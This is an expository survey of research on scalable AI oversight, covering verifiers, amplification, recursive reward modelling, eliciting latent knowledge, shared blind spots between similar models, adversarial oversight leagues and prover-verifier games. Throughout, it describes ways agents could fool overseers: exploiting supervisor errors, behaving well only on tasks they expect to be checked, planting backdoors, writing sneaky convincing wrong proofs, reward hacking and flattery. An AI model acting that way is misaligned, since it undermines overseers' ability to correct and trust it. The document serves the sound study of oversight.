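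Rewarding the majority answer makes the model give it more often, even when it is wrong. If the correct answer is 12 but nine of the ten attempts give 15, every reward is wrong. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics by majority vote alone, the share of correct rewards fell from near 95% to about 80%, while the share of correct labels stayed around 70%. Discarding questions with weak majorities helped only for a while, because the model soon gave nearly unanimous answers whether they were right or wrong.

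The remedy is to train the same model as a verifier. After each vote, the model checks up to eight of the solutions that reached the majority answer, and the program drops the question unless more than half pass. The verifier's training labels also come from the vote. It is trained to approve solutions with the majority answer and reject an equal number with the rarest answer. With this addition, more than 90% of rewards stayed correct throughout training, and the share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88%. The verifier caught about 22% of wrong answers at the start and nearly 50% by the end, while wrongly discarding about 5% of right ones.

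A verifier can correct the vote that trained it. The likely reason is that the vote is right on most questions, so the verifier mainly learns what sound reasoning looks like and can then tell when a popular wrong answer lacks it. When Pan and colleagues froze the verifier, the agent's first-attempt accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from 69.0% to 64.6%, about the same as with voting alone. But even the trained verifier accepted half of the wrong answers. On a topic where the model usually makes the same mistake, the vote would train the verifier to accept that mistake.

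He and colleagues tried a related method on science questions, which are harder to check than mathematics. One model writes both solutions and ways of checking them, such as testing whether the units are consistent. A solution's reward is the share of these checks that it passes. The model could learn to write trivial checks that every solution passes, so the researchers also reward checks for differing from one another. They trained Qwen3-8B first on 4,000 labelled questions and then on 30,000 unlabelled ones. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, rose from 61.6% to 65.7%, a gain of eight correct answers.

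When the researchers skipped the labelled stage, the model did worse on several benchmarks than before any training. With as few as 400 labelled questions, it did better than the untrained model. Agreement could therefore supplement a small amount of ground truth but not replace it. The method also relies on a frozen judge with 235 billion weights, about 30 times the size of the agent, to apply each check to each solution. Some of the improvement may come from that judge.

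### Who checks the checker

For some tasks there is no ground truth to extend. Suppose a company has to decide whether its next AI agent is safe to deploy, and wants to train an overseer to assess the evidence. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) single out tasks like this one, which have no clear criteria and which humans systematically misjudge. More human labels do not help, because they repeat the same errors. An agent that learns from those labels will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice.

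Repeated checking does not solve this problem either. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that each support the conclusion that a new agent is safe. If all ten rely on the same false theory of how such agents behave, they can all be wrong together. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to produce papers with the same flaw. In most sciences later results would expose the error, but here it might come to light only when the deployed agent causes harm.

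Adding another overseer raises the question of where its own labels come from. In DeepSeek's system, the verifier judged the agent, the meta-verifier judged the verifier, and mathematicians' ratings trained the meta-verifier. The chain could end with human ratings because each level's task was easier than the one below it. Writing a proof is harder than finding a flaw in it, which is harder than confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out. An expert can confirm a flaw even in a proof they couldn't have written. No similar shortcut exists for confirming that a proof has no flaws, and the labelling rule labelled a proof as flawless when nobody found a flaw.

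Judging a plan's safety depends mainly on the second kind of claim, that nothing important is wrong. One can divide the question into smaller ones for people or amplified overseers to answer. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of these still require judgment, such as how much an experiment on one deliberately flawed model reveals about a different agent. They think dividing the question is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how far this holds for safety research.

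One proposal is to test oversight methods on questions that an expert can answer and a non-expert cannot. The non-expert works with the overseer, and the expert's answer serves as ground truth. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work on harder questions. Passing shows only that the method can make up for the gap between a non-expert and an expert, and the gap between an expert and a more capable agent might be of a different kind.

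## One model in both roles

A developer can keep the capability gap near zero by using the same model as both agent and overseer. Anything that improves the agent's general ability then improves the overseer's too. Li and colleagues did this by training one language model to solve mathematics problems and check the solutions, and DeepSeek started its agent each round from the verifier's weights.

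An overseer with the same rating as its agent wins only half the time, so it needs some other advantage to be reliable, such as an easier job, more time or help from a person. Christiano has proposed two designs with this in mind. In one, a planner and its supervisor share a single network and a person works with the supervisor. In the other, amplification, several copies of the current agent oversee the next version.

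### Two heads on one network

Christiano described the shared network in December 2022, in a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture. The planner proposes actions, and the supervisor answers questions about what those actions would do. Each is an output head, a small part at the end of the network. The layers before the heads turn the input into a long list of numbers, and each head computes a different output from that same list.

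Training works roughly like this:

1. The planner proposes an action, such as turning on a machine.
2. A person asks the supervisor about the effects, for example what will happen to the temperature in the room. The supervisor might reply that there is a 30% chance of it falling and a 70% chance of it staying the same.
3. The person asks more questions to find out how good that answer is and whether another would be better.
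4. The person scores the action by its likely consequences, which gives the planner its reward. The person also scores the answer for accuracy, which gives the supervisor a separate reward.
5. The training program adjusts each head to raise its own reward, and adjusts the shared layers to raise both.

Christiano usually imagines the person scoring an action before anyone carries it out. If the planner proposes using a calculator and the supervisor rates this as risky, the planner gets a low reward for the proposal. If the planner does use the calculator, both heads receive the result.

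Alfour at first took the proposal to mean repeatedly training a planner and then fine-tuning a supervisor on top of it, in rounds short enough to keep the gap small. Christiano's version links the two more closely because the shared layers are trained on both jobs throughout. A network trained only to plan might never develop internal representations that are useful for explaining its plans.

Christiano's standard is that the supervisor's answers should be at least as accurate as the planner's implicit beliefs, so the supervisor doesn't have to foresee everything. If the network has in some sense worked out that a plan would lock people out of their own computers, the supervisor should report this and the plan should get a low reward. If nothing in the network predicts the harm, the plan is an honest mistake. Such mistakes can do serious damage, but Christiano is mainly concerned with agents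 that deliberately use their abilities against people.

### Could the planner learn what the supervisor cannot?

Alfour doubted that the supervisor would keep up. In his thought experiment, the supervisor and a person can judge a plan's effects up to a day ahead, and the planner learns to avoid plans that go wrong within that time. Then the planner becomes able to plan years ahead. It proposes a plan that looks harmless over a day but ends badly, and the supervisor and the person approve it.

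Christiano objected that the thought experiment doesn't explain how the planner gained its new ability. Whatever lets a planner trained on timescales of days reason about years might also work for the supervisor. For instance, both could chain short predictions together, and a method that works for ten steps may also work for a thousand. He challenged Alfour to name a mechanism that would help the planner but not the supervisor.

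Alfour answered that a planner trained on harder and harder real-world tasks will eventually learn general ways of finding new methods. It might search the internet for teaching techniques, try nine that fail, and discover that the tenth works. He did not see how a supervisor that only answers questions would learn the same things. But in Christiano's design, the planner and supervisor heads both train on the results of all ten attempts, even though the planner chose the experiments, so the example gives neither an advantage. Alfour then raised a different worry, about agents that come to rely on tools and notes outside the network.

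Christiano's reply convincingly answers the general claim that a supervisor must fall behind whenever its agent learns something new. But it does not prove that the supervisor will keep up, because the two heads learn different things from the same data. The planner gets credit for anything that improves its plans, the supervisor only for answers to questions that somebody asks and can assess. Suppose the network learns from sales records that competitors usually respond to a price cut after about two years. The planner can use this immediately, but if nobody asks about competitors during training, the supervisor gets no practice at describing this pattern.

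Sharing layers may even help the planner get a bad plan approved. The planner has access to the internal numbers behind the supervisor's verdict, so it could learn to predict that verdict. The design removes the gap in general ability, but training would still reward any plan that the supervisor and the person overrate, so the pressure to exploit an overseer's errors, described in premise 2, remains.

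### Assistants trained on easier tasks

Christiano mentioned in passing that Jan Leike's plan differs from his own on shared data, but did not explain how. Leike was then leading alignment research at OpenAI. In his accounts of the plan, Leike does not discuss whether the agent and its overseer see the same data. He does write that they train on different tasks, which may be what Christiano meant.

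In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) sorts tasks into levels. People can reliably evaluate level-one tasks on their own, level-two tasks with help from an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, and level-three tasks with help from a level-two assistant. Leike calls this method recursive reward modelling. Writing a large program might be a level-two task, because a person would miss many of the bugs but could confirm one that an assistant pointed out. If proving that the bug exists takes a complicated test case, the person may need another assistant to check the test case.

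Leike's assistant therefore trains on easier tasks than the agent it helps to supervise, while Christiano's two heads train on the same episodes. Leike's arrangement lets people trace every assistant's training back to judgments they could make themselves, but the assistant may lack knowledge the agent picked up from its harder tasks. To make up for this, evaluating the agent's work has to be easier than producing it.

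Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, argues that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, even in research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while its four reviews together take perhaps 12. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. But if each committee accepts a quarter of papers, they would agree about 62% of the time even if they decided at random (0.25² + 0.75²). Reviewers who agree may also share a mistaken idea of what good research is.

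Leike also gives examples where evaluation may be the harder job. If a program might contain malicious code, the evaluator can't safely run it, and rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw. An agent could plant a backdoor in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. In both examples the agent is working against its overseer, so evaluation may lose its advantage where oversight matters most.

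Another difficulty is that an agent may be better than people at telling which level a task belongs to. It could then behave well on level-three tasks, where it expects reliable evaluation, and do as it likes on tasks it recognises as level four. Leike suggested sometimes evaluating the assistants themselves, but said he did not know how to determine a task's level reliably.

He did have a way to test whether assistants help, which he credited to his colleague William Saunders. Researchers insert a subtle flaw into a real answer. They show an evaluator either the original or the flawed version, with or without an assistant, and record whether the evaluator finds the flaw. Because the researchers inserted the flaw, they know the right verdict even on a task that is otherwise hard to check. In an experiment on text summaries, critiques written by a model helped people find 50% more flaws. This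 kind of test can be misleading if one model both inserts the flaws and assists the evaluator, since it may be good at guessing what sort of flaw it would have inserted.

Leike does not expect the method to work at every level. In *Alignment MVP* (2022), he aims for an AI system that can do useful alignment research and help people find better methods, and a few levels might be enough for that. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he says he prefers to think of the problem as supervising AI on hard tasks instead of supervising an agent smarter than its overseers. The important question is then how hard a task people can evaluate with their assistants' help.

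### A team of copies as the overseer

Amplification gives the overseer its advantage by letting it do more work than the agent. Christiano's first detailed version was ALBA, which he published in 2016. It runs as a loop:

1. A person trains a first agent, which is limited in some way. It may have to answer quickly, for example.
2. The developer amplifies this agent with more time or more copies, which makes it slower but more capable.
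3. The amplified agent supplies the reward for training a second agent, which is again quick but better than the first.
4. The developer amplifies the second agent, which then trains a third, and so on.

The developer never has to find an overseer more capable than the agent, because each agent is amplified and then oversees the next. The person trains only the first agent directly, so the method depends on every later agent preserving what the person wanted.

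That may not happen. Suppose the first agent has learned to promote human happiness in the circumstances people normally meet. A later, more capable agent can create circumstances nobody has met, such as new drugs or new ways of persuading people. The first agent may judge happiness badly there, even though its judgment never failed in any situation it could produce itself. Each step in the loop would then pass on a goal that becomes less suitable as the agents become more powerful.

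In the version that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published in 2018, the person stays involved throughout. The person breaks a question into smaller ones, has copies of the current agent answer them, and combines the answers. The agent then learns to give the same final answer by itself in one go. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes this as training a model M to imitate Amp(M), where Amp(M) is a person answering a question with access to M. It also describes an extension in which Amp(M) oversees M each time the imitation target changes, so the person and M together both supply the answers M learns from and oversee M as it learns.

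The team has to produce good answers if the agent learns by imitating it, but if the team only scores the agent's answers, it can benefit from evaluation being easier than production. In a 2022 post, Leike gives this as a reason to prefer recursive reward modelling to amplification by imitation. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but expected many important applications to learn a reward from the team instead.

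### What the 2018 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small computing problems. In one, the agent sees a rule for rearranging up to 64 items, called a permutation, and has to say where a given item ends up after up to 63 rounds. The others included finding the shortest route through a network and working out the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables.

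Suppose the question is where item x ends up after 12 rounds. The expert doesn't work this out, but asks one copy of the agent where x is after 6 rounds. If the answer is y, the expert asks another copy where y is after 6 more rounds, and that is the final answer. In symbols, where σ is one round of the rule:

σ¹²(x) = σ⁶(σ⁶(x))

The team can therefore handle 12 rounds once the agent can handle 6. The agent trains on the team's answers until it can handle 12 rounds by itself, and then the team can handle 24.

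At the start of training, the agent answers at random, so it can't help the expert. The expert can still do two or three rounds alone by looking up one round at a time, so the agent learns these first. On the permutation task, the agent stayed slightly less accurate than the team, as expected, since it was learning to copy the team. The overseer therefore kept a small lead without any separate training.

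Several parts of the procedure ran at the same time. To save the expert's effort, the researchers trained a second model to imitate how the expert splits up questions and combines answers. This imitator worked with copies of the agent to produce most of the training data. Because the agent's answers kept changing, the imitator had to keep learning too. The team also used an average of the agent's recent weights instead of its latest ones, which seemed to make training more stable in early tests.

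The agents learned all five tasks and needed at most modestly more training steps than agents trained on the correct answers. Each question took about twice as much computing, because the team had to produce an answer before the agent could learn from it. But amplification required less expert effort, because learning how to divide a problem took far less data than learning to solve it. Amplification needed the expert between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

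These results show that the loop can run without collapsing, even though the agent learns from a target that depends on the agent itself. This was not obvious, because errors can build up. If an agent answers questions about 6 rounds correctly 99% of the time, a team that asks it twice will answer questions about 12 rounds correctly about 98% of the time. If each new agent copies the team perfectly, the team's accuracy will fall to about 96% for 24 rounds and 92% for 48. The tasks were small enough for the agents to learn well anyway, but a long investigation might need thousands of answers, and a team that could not detect errors would need every answer to be extremely reliable.

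The "expert" was also a short program, since each problem has a known method for dividing it. The experiments therefore don't test whether people can divide real problems usefully. Christiano and colleagues argue that they can, and give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. Copies of the agent could separately estimate building costs, forecast demand, and look for groups of passengers that each design would serve badly. A person would then weigh the findings, which involves value judgments as well as facts. The division doesn't have to be efficient, because the agent can still learn from a team of ten copies that does only 10% better than one copy.

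The strongest reason for doubt is that some thinking may not divide into smaller parts. A chess master often sees a good move without being able to list the steps that led to it, and ten weaker players answering small questions might never find it. Christiano himself has said that the approach could fail if important parts of thinking are too large to learn safely from a person and cannot safely be divided. If so, an agent that learned such skills in some other way would become more capable than any overseer made from a team of its less skilled earlier versions.

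### When the supervisor does not report what the network knows

An overseer may see everything its agent sees and have more computing power, but still not know what the agent knows. Christiano calls the task of closing this gap informed oversight. The overseer needs to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is, which is easier than understanding the agent completely but can still be hard. Suppose an agent writes a short story by copying the plot of an obscure novel. The agent's processing used the novel, so it may contain a clear sign of the copying. An overseer that reads only the story would have to recognise the novel or search every book that might be the source.

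The LessWrong entry *Informed oversight* points out that showing the overseer the agent's reasoning along with its output helps only if the overseer understands something about how the agent thinks. A list of a network's internal numbers would mean little to a person. Putting the planner and supervisor on one network as separate heads partly solves this problem, because the supervisor learns from the same internal numbers that the planner uses. The problem is harder for amplification, because the team consists of copies of an earlier agent, and the new agent may have learned something the copies don't know.

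Even with two heads, the supervisor may not use the knowledge available to it. In the discussion with Alfour, Christiano said his work focused on this case, where the planner implicitly understands something but the supervisor's answers don't reflect it. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, calls the problem of getting a model to report such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge".

Christiano gave Alfour a reason to expect honest answers. Training can always find a supervisor that reports what the network believes, so it will settle on a different one only if that one scores better. But people assign the scores, and they make mistakes. Suppose they grade the supervisor on 1,000 questions and are wrong about 50. A supervisor that correctly reports what the network knows will match their opinion on 950 questions, while one that predicts what people will believe can match it on all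 1,000. Training will therefore favour the second supervisor, although it is less honest.

Better grading would reduce this incentive but not remove the problem. If people were right about all 1,000 questions, both supervisors would get full marks, and training on those scores would not favour either. The two would differ only on questions that people can't answer, where the developer needs the supervisor most. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* warns that the company's own models could come to give evaluators pleasing answers at the expense of true ones.

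Leike's 2022 post considers an AI system that predicts biological processes very accurately but can't explain its predictions to people. If the system designs a drug, an equally capable assistant helping people evaluate it can't explain the drug's effects either. People could then learn whether the drug is safe only from trials, which might miss harm that takes many years to appear.

Leike proposes rejecting work that comes without evidence. Suppose an agent writes a program that relies on a certain number being prime, and the agent can reliably guess that it is but can't show why. The assistant can at least point out that the evidence is missing, and the developer can then discard the program. This protects people whether the agent is right or is trying to slip in a bug. But they also lose correct work that the agent can't justify, and they may have to use slower programs or do the task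 themselves. Leike thinks this loss could be acceptable in alignment research, where a system is useful even if it shares only part of what it has learned.

A rule that rejects unexplained work would be much more costly in a competitive business. A company whose agent designed drugs by reliable intuition, but couldn't explain the designs, would have a strong incentive to use the drugs, particularly if its competitors were doing the same. The rule may therefore be hardest to maintain where the agent's abilities go far beyond what it can explain.

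Leike also had some evidence that models at the time were not withholding much. His team at OpenAI trained a model to tell good answers from flawed ones, and separately had it write criticisms of answers. Flaws that the model could recognise but didn't mention in its criticisms counted toward what the team called the discriminator-critique gap. The gap was surprisingly small, and the team struggled to produce a clear case of such withholding even with programming tasks made for the purpose. But the gap did not shrink as models got larger.

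This measure can find only some kinds of hidden knowledge. The discriminator learns from labels marking flawed answers, so training doesn't teach it to report kinds of flaws that the labels miss. The measurements also date from 2022 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable and have far more knowledge that they could fail to report.

### Shared blind spots

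Even a supervisor that reports everything the network has learned will be wrong wherever the network is wrong. If the network has learned that a harmful chemical is safe, the planner will use it and the supervisor will approve. Neither role is withholding information, so more questions from a person will only produce the same false answer. An overseer with different training might have caught the error.

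Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the similarity of two models affects oversight. Counting how often the models agree would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. The researchers therefore compare the agreement they observe with the agreement they would expect from two models with the same accuracy but unrelated errors:

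κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Unrelated errors give a κ of 0, and two models that always give the same answers with full confidence have a κ of 1. For questions with more than two options, κ distinguishes between making the same mistake and making different ones, and it accounts for each model's confidence.

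Nine models then judged, without an answer key, the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions in subjects such as law and physics. The researchers calculated similarity from a multiple-choice version of the questions, which also gave each model's true accuracy. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

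Some of that correlation arises because accurate models resemble each other and also deserve higher scores. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, so judges still favoured models similar to themselves, though larger, more capable judges generally did so less. A model that judges its own work is the extreme case of similarity, and Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models preferred their own output.

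Models also learned less from models similar to them. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment of Burns and colleagues with 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The more the strong student's errors resembled its weak teacher's, the less it gained (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy). The student correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that its teacher got right but a strong model trained on correct labels got wrong. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since the tasks offered only two choices, but the result suggests that a weaker model can sometimes supply knowledge that a stronger one lacks, and that a copy of the stronger model would supply less.

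Using a different model as the overseer may help less than it seems. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes tended to be. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. If the trend has continued, leading models from rival companies may share many blind spots.

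These are correlations, so they don't show that making a judge less similar would by itself make it fairer. To test that, researchers would need to change a model's similarity without changing its ability, which nobody knew how to do reliably. The similarity scores come only from multiple-choice questions, and the models date from early 2025 or before. It is also unclear how much the results apply to tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Goel and colleagues suggest that the advantage of checking may be greater when the two models differ more.

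A copy of the agent can still catch many of its mistakes, as DeepSeek's small model did for Canale and Soulis. Some errors come from carelessness or from losing track of a long task, and reviewing the work with a different question can reveal them. Errors that come from a false belief are more likely to survive even repeated checks by the same model.

The two roles may also share aims, so if training has given the model bad aims, the supervisor may approve plans that serve them.

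A developer who wants to keep the benefits of a shared network could add a second overseer with different training. That overseer may know less about the agent's work, so its objections will often be mistaken and someone will have to check them. But it only has to catch some of the errors that the first one misses. The developer could test several candidates on tasks with known answers and choose the one that most often recognises bad plans the shared network has both proposed and approved, even if it isn't the most capable model.

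## Adversarial training that raises both together

A second overseer can catch errors that a shared network repeats, but only if it has learned to recognise them. In adversarial training, it learns from examples the agent supplies. The agent earns reward for getting bad work past the overseer, and the overseer then trains on the bad work it missed, so each side's task gets harder as the other improves.

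### The oversight league

Bricman's oversight league applies this idea to AI safety. It rests on five assumptions:

1. Nobody will find an exact formula for human values before very powerful AI arrives, so the overseer has to be an approximate model of them.
2. A sufficiently capable agent can fool any fixed overseer, and an agent that keeps improving faster than its overseer will eventually fool it.
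3. People cannot improve as overseers fast enough to keep up, so a machine has to do the job.
4. An agent can learn from an overseer that is slightly ahead of it, but only within a fairly narrow range.
5. Even a small lead for the agent is catastrophic, because the agent can use it to gain a lasting advantage without the overseer noticing.

Assumption 2 places all players on one scale of capability, which is doubtful because their skills are uneven. If all five assumptions hold, the overseer must keep improving and never fall behind.

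The proposal borrows its structure from AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. As *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports, AlphaStar reached a higher rating than 99.8% of officially ranked players. It learned in a league where some players trained only to find weaknesses in others. An oversight league would similarly train each side against several versions of its opponent:

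- Against the latest version, the agent looks for the overseer's current blind spots, and the overseer learns the agent's newest tricks.
- Against a mixture of past versions, both sides practise what they might otherwise forget. An overseer that learned to catch a new trick but forgot an old one would leave the agent free to go back to it.
- Against simulated future versions, only the overseer trains. The program plays several more rounds of training forward, then adjusts the present overseer to do well at the end of them. This discourages changes that the agent could soon counter.

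The look-ahead comes from *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), a method for training image generators in which the network that makes the images accounts for several simulated updates to the network that judges them. Bricman would give the look-ahead to the judge instead. Unlike extra updates for one side, it also accounts for how the opponent's learning would respond to each change.

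The overseer would also get training that the agent doesn't. In adversarial robustness training, a program makes small changes to an input, within set limits, to cause the largest possible error. The overseer then learns the right judgment for the altered input. In what Bricman calls contrastive dreaming, the program can change the input a great deal. It searches for the input the overseer rates most highly, and the overseer then learns to reject that input. Similarly, a picture repeatedly changed to raise an image classifier's "dog" score can end up looking nothing like a real dog. Contrastive dreaming assumes that the highest-rated input is bad, which becomes less likely as the overseer improves.

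Some evidence suggests that extra training of this kind helps. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that adversarially trained reward models produced agents that another language model preferred and that drifted less from their starting point. The reward model with the strongest version of this training was less accurate on ordinary examples than one without adversarial training, but it still produced better agents.

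Bricman also suggests giving only the overseer tools for inspecting its opponent's internals. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea by training one model to exploit a frozen reward model and another, the auditor, to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained in one area helped suppress exploits in others. But the exploiting behavior also generalized. After the exploiting model learned to game coding tasks, it flattered users more, although its training had not rewarded flattery.

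### Why the overseer needs a lead

Equal capability would give the overseer only even odds, and it would not last. Training is uneven, so two models that are equal on average will take turns being ahead. Under assumption 5, the overseer loses for good the first time the agent gets ahead.

Suppose the gap varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 50 Elo points. If the overseer leads by 100 points on average, the agent will be ahead in about 2% of rounds, but over 100 independent rounds it has a 90% chance of getting ahead at least once. An average lead of 200 points reduces that chance to about 0.3%, though the agent would still win some individual games.

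Assumption 4 favors a smaller lead, because an agent that always loses may not learn how to improve. Bricman therefore wants the overseer's lead to be large enough to withstand bad luck but small enough for the agent to learn. As evidence that such a range exists, Bricman points out that generative adversarial networks (GANs) do work, although they are notoriously hard to train.

### The precedent in image generation

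The design dates from 2014, when Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images. A discriminator sees both real and generated images and estimates the probability D that each one is real. The researchers compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks train on the same quantity:

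V = average of log D(real image) + average of log(1 − D(generated image))

The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's updates lower it. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x))

If a kind of image is three times as common among real images as among generated ones, D is 0.75. The generator can then lower V by making more images of that kind. Once its images have the same distribution as the real ones, D is 0.5 everywhere and the discriminator does no better than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if both networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator becomes optimal at every step, but real networks meet neither condition.

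In practice, either side can get too far ahead. If the generator trains for too long without an update to the discriminator, it may produce nearly the same image whatever random numbers it receives. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario" and warned that the two networks must stay synchronised. The failure resembles an agent repeating whatever a frozen overseer rates highly.

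If the discriminator becomes much better than the generator, the generator stops learning. The training signal from a generated image is proportional to D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the image is real, so the signal is 500 times weaker when D is 0.001 than when D is 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise log D instead, which gives a signal proportional to 1 − D that is strong when the discriminator is confident the image is fake. However, *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) found that this could make training very unstable.

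Arjovsky and Bottou also explained why discriminators win so easily. Real images and generated images each make up a very thin slice of all possible pixel arrangements, and the two slices hardly overlap, just as two lines drawn at random through a room almost never meet. A perfect discriminator can therefore exist even when the generated images look very good. When the researchers froze a generator and trained a new discriminator against it, the discriminator sometimes reached nearly perfect accuracy in under 50 updates. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) reports that in the same kind of test, the generator's learning signal shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator updates.

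These results support assumption 4 for image generators, but less clearly for language models. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that text consists of discrete tokens, so the discriminator's score becomes a reward for reinforcement learning. If the training algorithm rescales the scores within each group of answers, eight answers scored from 0.001 to 0.008 produce the same updates as eight scored from 0.1 to 0.8. The agent can then learn from a far stronger overseer, as long as the overseer still ranks the agent's poor attempts correctly. Agents can learn even from an answer key, which is as far ahead of them as anything could be, as long as some of their answers are right. A language-model overseer could probably have a larger lead than Bricman assumes if it gives graded scores rather than just rejections.

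### Keeping the two in balance

One remedy is to train the two networks at different speeds. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) gives each network its own learning rate, which sets how far its weights move in each update. If the generator changes slowly enough, the discriminator can nearly finish adapting to it before it changes much again. A generator that changes too fast keeps forcing the discriminator to adapt to new outputs before the generator has used what the discriminator just learned.

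Heusel and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this method reaches a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can do better by slightly changing its own weights. With equal rates, the available theory guarantees only that training keeps returning to a possibly very large region around the solution. Separate rates also gave better results in their experiments. However, the overseer's judgments can still be wrong at an equilibrium, because reaching one means only that both sides have stopped improving by small steps.

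More recent systems give the two sides different numbers of updates. *CoRe* (2026), which trains a video generator alongside its reward model, updates the reward model five to ten times for every generator step. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) instead updates the agent five times for every discriminator update during its first 200 steps. The right ratio seems to depend on which side learns faster in a given task, so a developer has to monitor both.

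*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines several remedies. It updates the discriminator several times per agent step and trains it on stored examples from earlier rounds as well as new ones, much as Bricman proposed. It also caps the size of each reward so that one extreme score cannot dominate an update.

Training the two models together can help a lot if the balance between them is kept under control. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), a student model learned to imitate a teacher model while a discriminator tried to tell their answers apart. When the discriminator was frozen, the student began reward hacking after about 300 steps, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were nothing like the teacher's. The student showed no sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps when the discriminator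 trained alongside it. *Cooper* had a similar result with two models that were not opponents.

### Games between a prover and a verifier

A GAN's discriminator judges whether something looks real, but an overseer usually has to judge whether a claim is true. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces a game for this purpose. The prover (the agent) always tries to get the verifier (the overseer) to answer "yes", while the verifier earns its reward for answering correctly. Their interests therefore align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

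In one experiment, a verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, or of the most similar patch if there was none, and the verifier learned to check that spot. This verifier could then reject false claims, whereas verifiers trained with provers that always cooperated were easy to deceive.

Anil and colleagues analysed eight versions of the game and found that the order of play matters. If the prover commits to a strategy first, its best choice is to send messages that reveal nothing about the answer. If both commit at once, the game can get stuck with the verifier ignoring the prover. Every equilibrium was a reliable method of proof only when the verifier committed first, before seeing the particular question, and chose its strategy expecting the prover's best reply. This supports Bricman's idea of training the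 overseer against simulated future agents, which also selects an overseer by how well it withstands the agent's response.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, played the game with language models from the GPT-4 family. The task was school-level mathematics, and an answer key was available throughout. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
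2. The prover trained against that verifier in one of two roles, assigned at random. In the helpful role, it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for solutions that were wrong and convincing.

Both models then went back to their original weights, and only the collected solutions carried over to the next round.

The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new provers solely to attack verifiers from different rounds. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4. When verifiers had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack on those from after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Since the attackers were new, the verifiers must have learned more than the habits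 of one opponent. But the attackers came from the same model family, so a very different agent might find other weaknesses.

The experiment also suggests that a smaller capability gap is not always better. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable at a ten-thousandth, where the verifier may have been too weak to check anything. It also failed when the two were the same size. The verifier did not become more robust over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they could not rule out a poor choice of training settings.

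### Accuracy and checkability

The game was meant to produce solutions that people could check. To test this, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected nearly 16,000 judgments. When a prover was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge with each round. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as the original model's solutions, which were correct less often.

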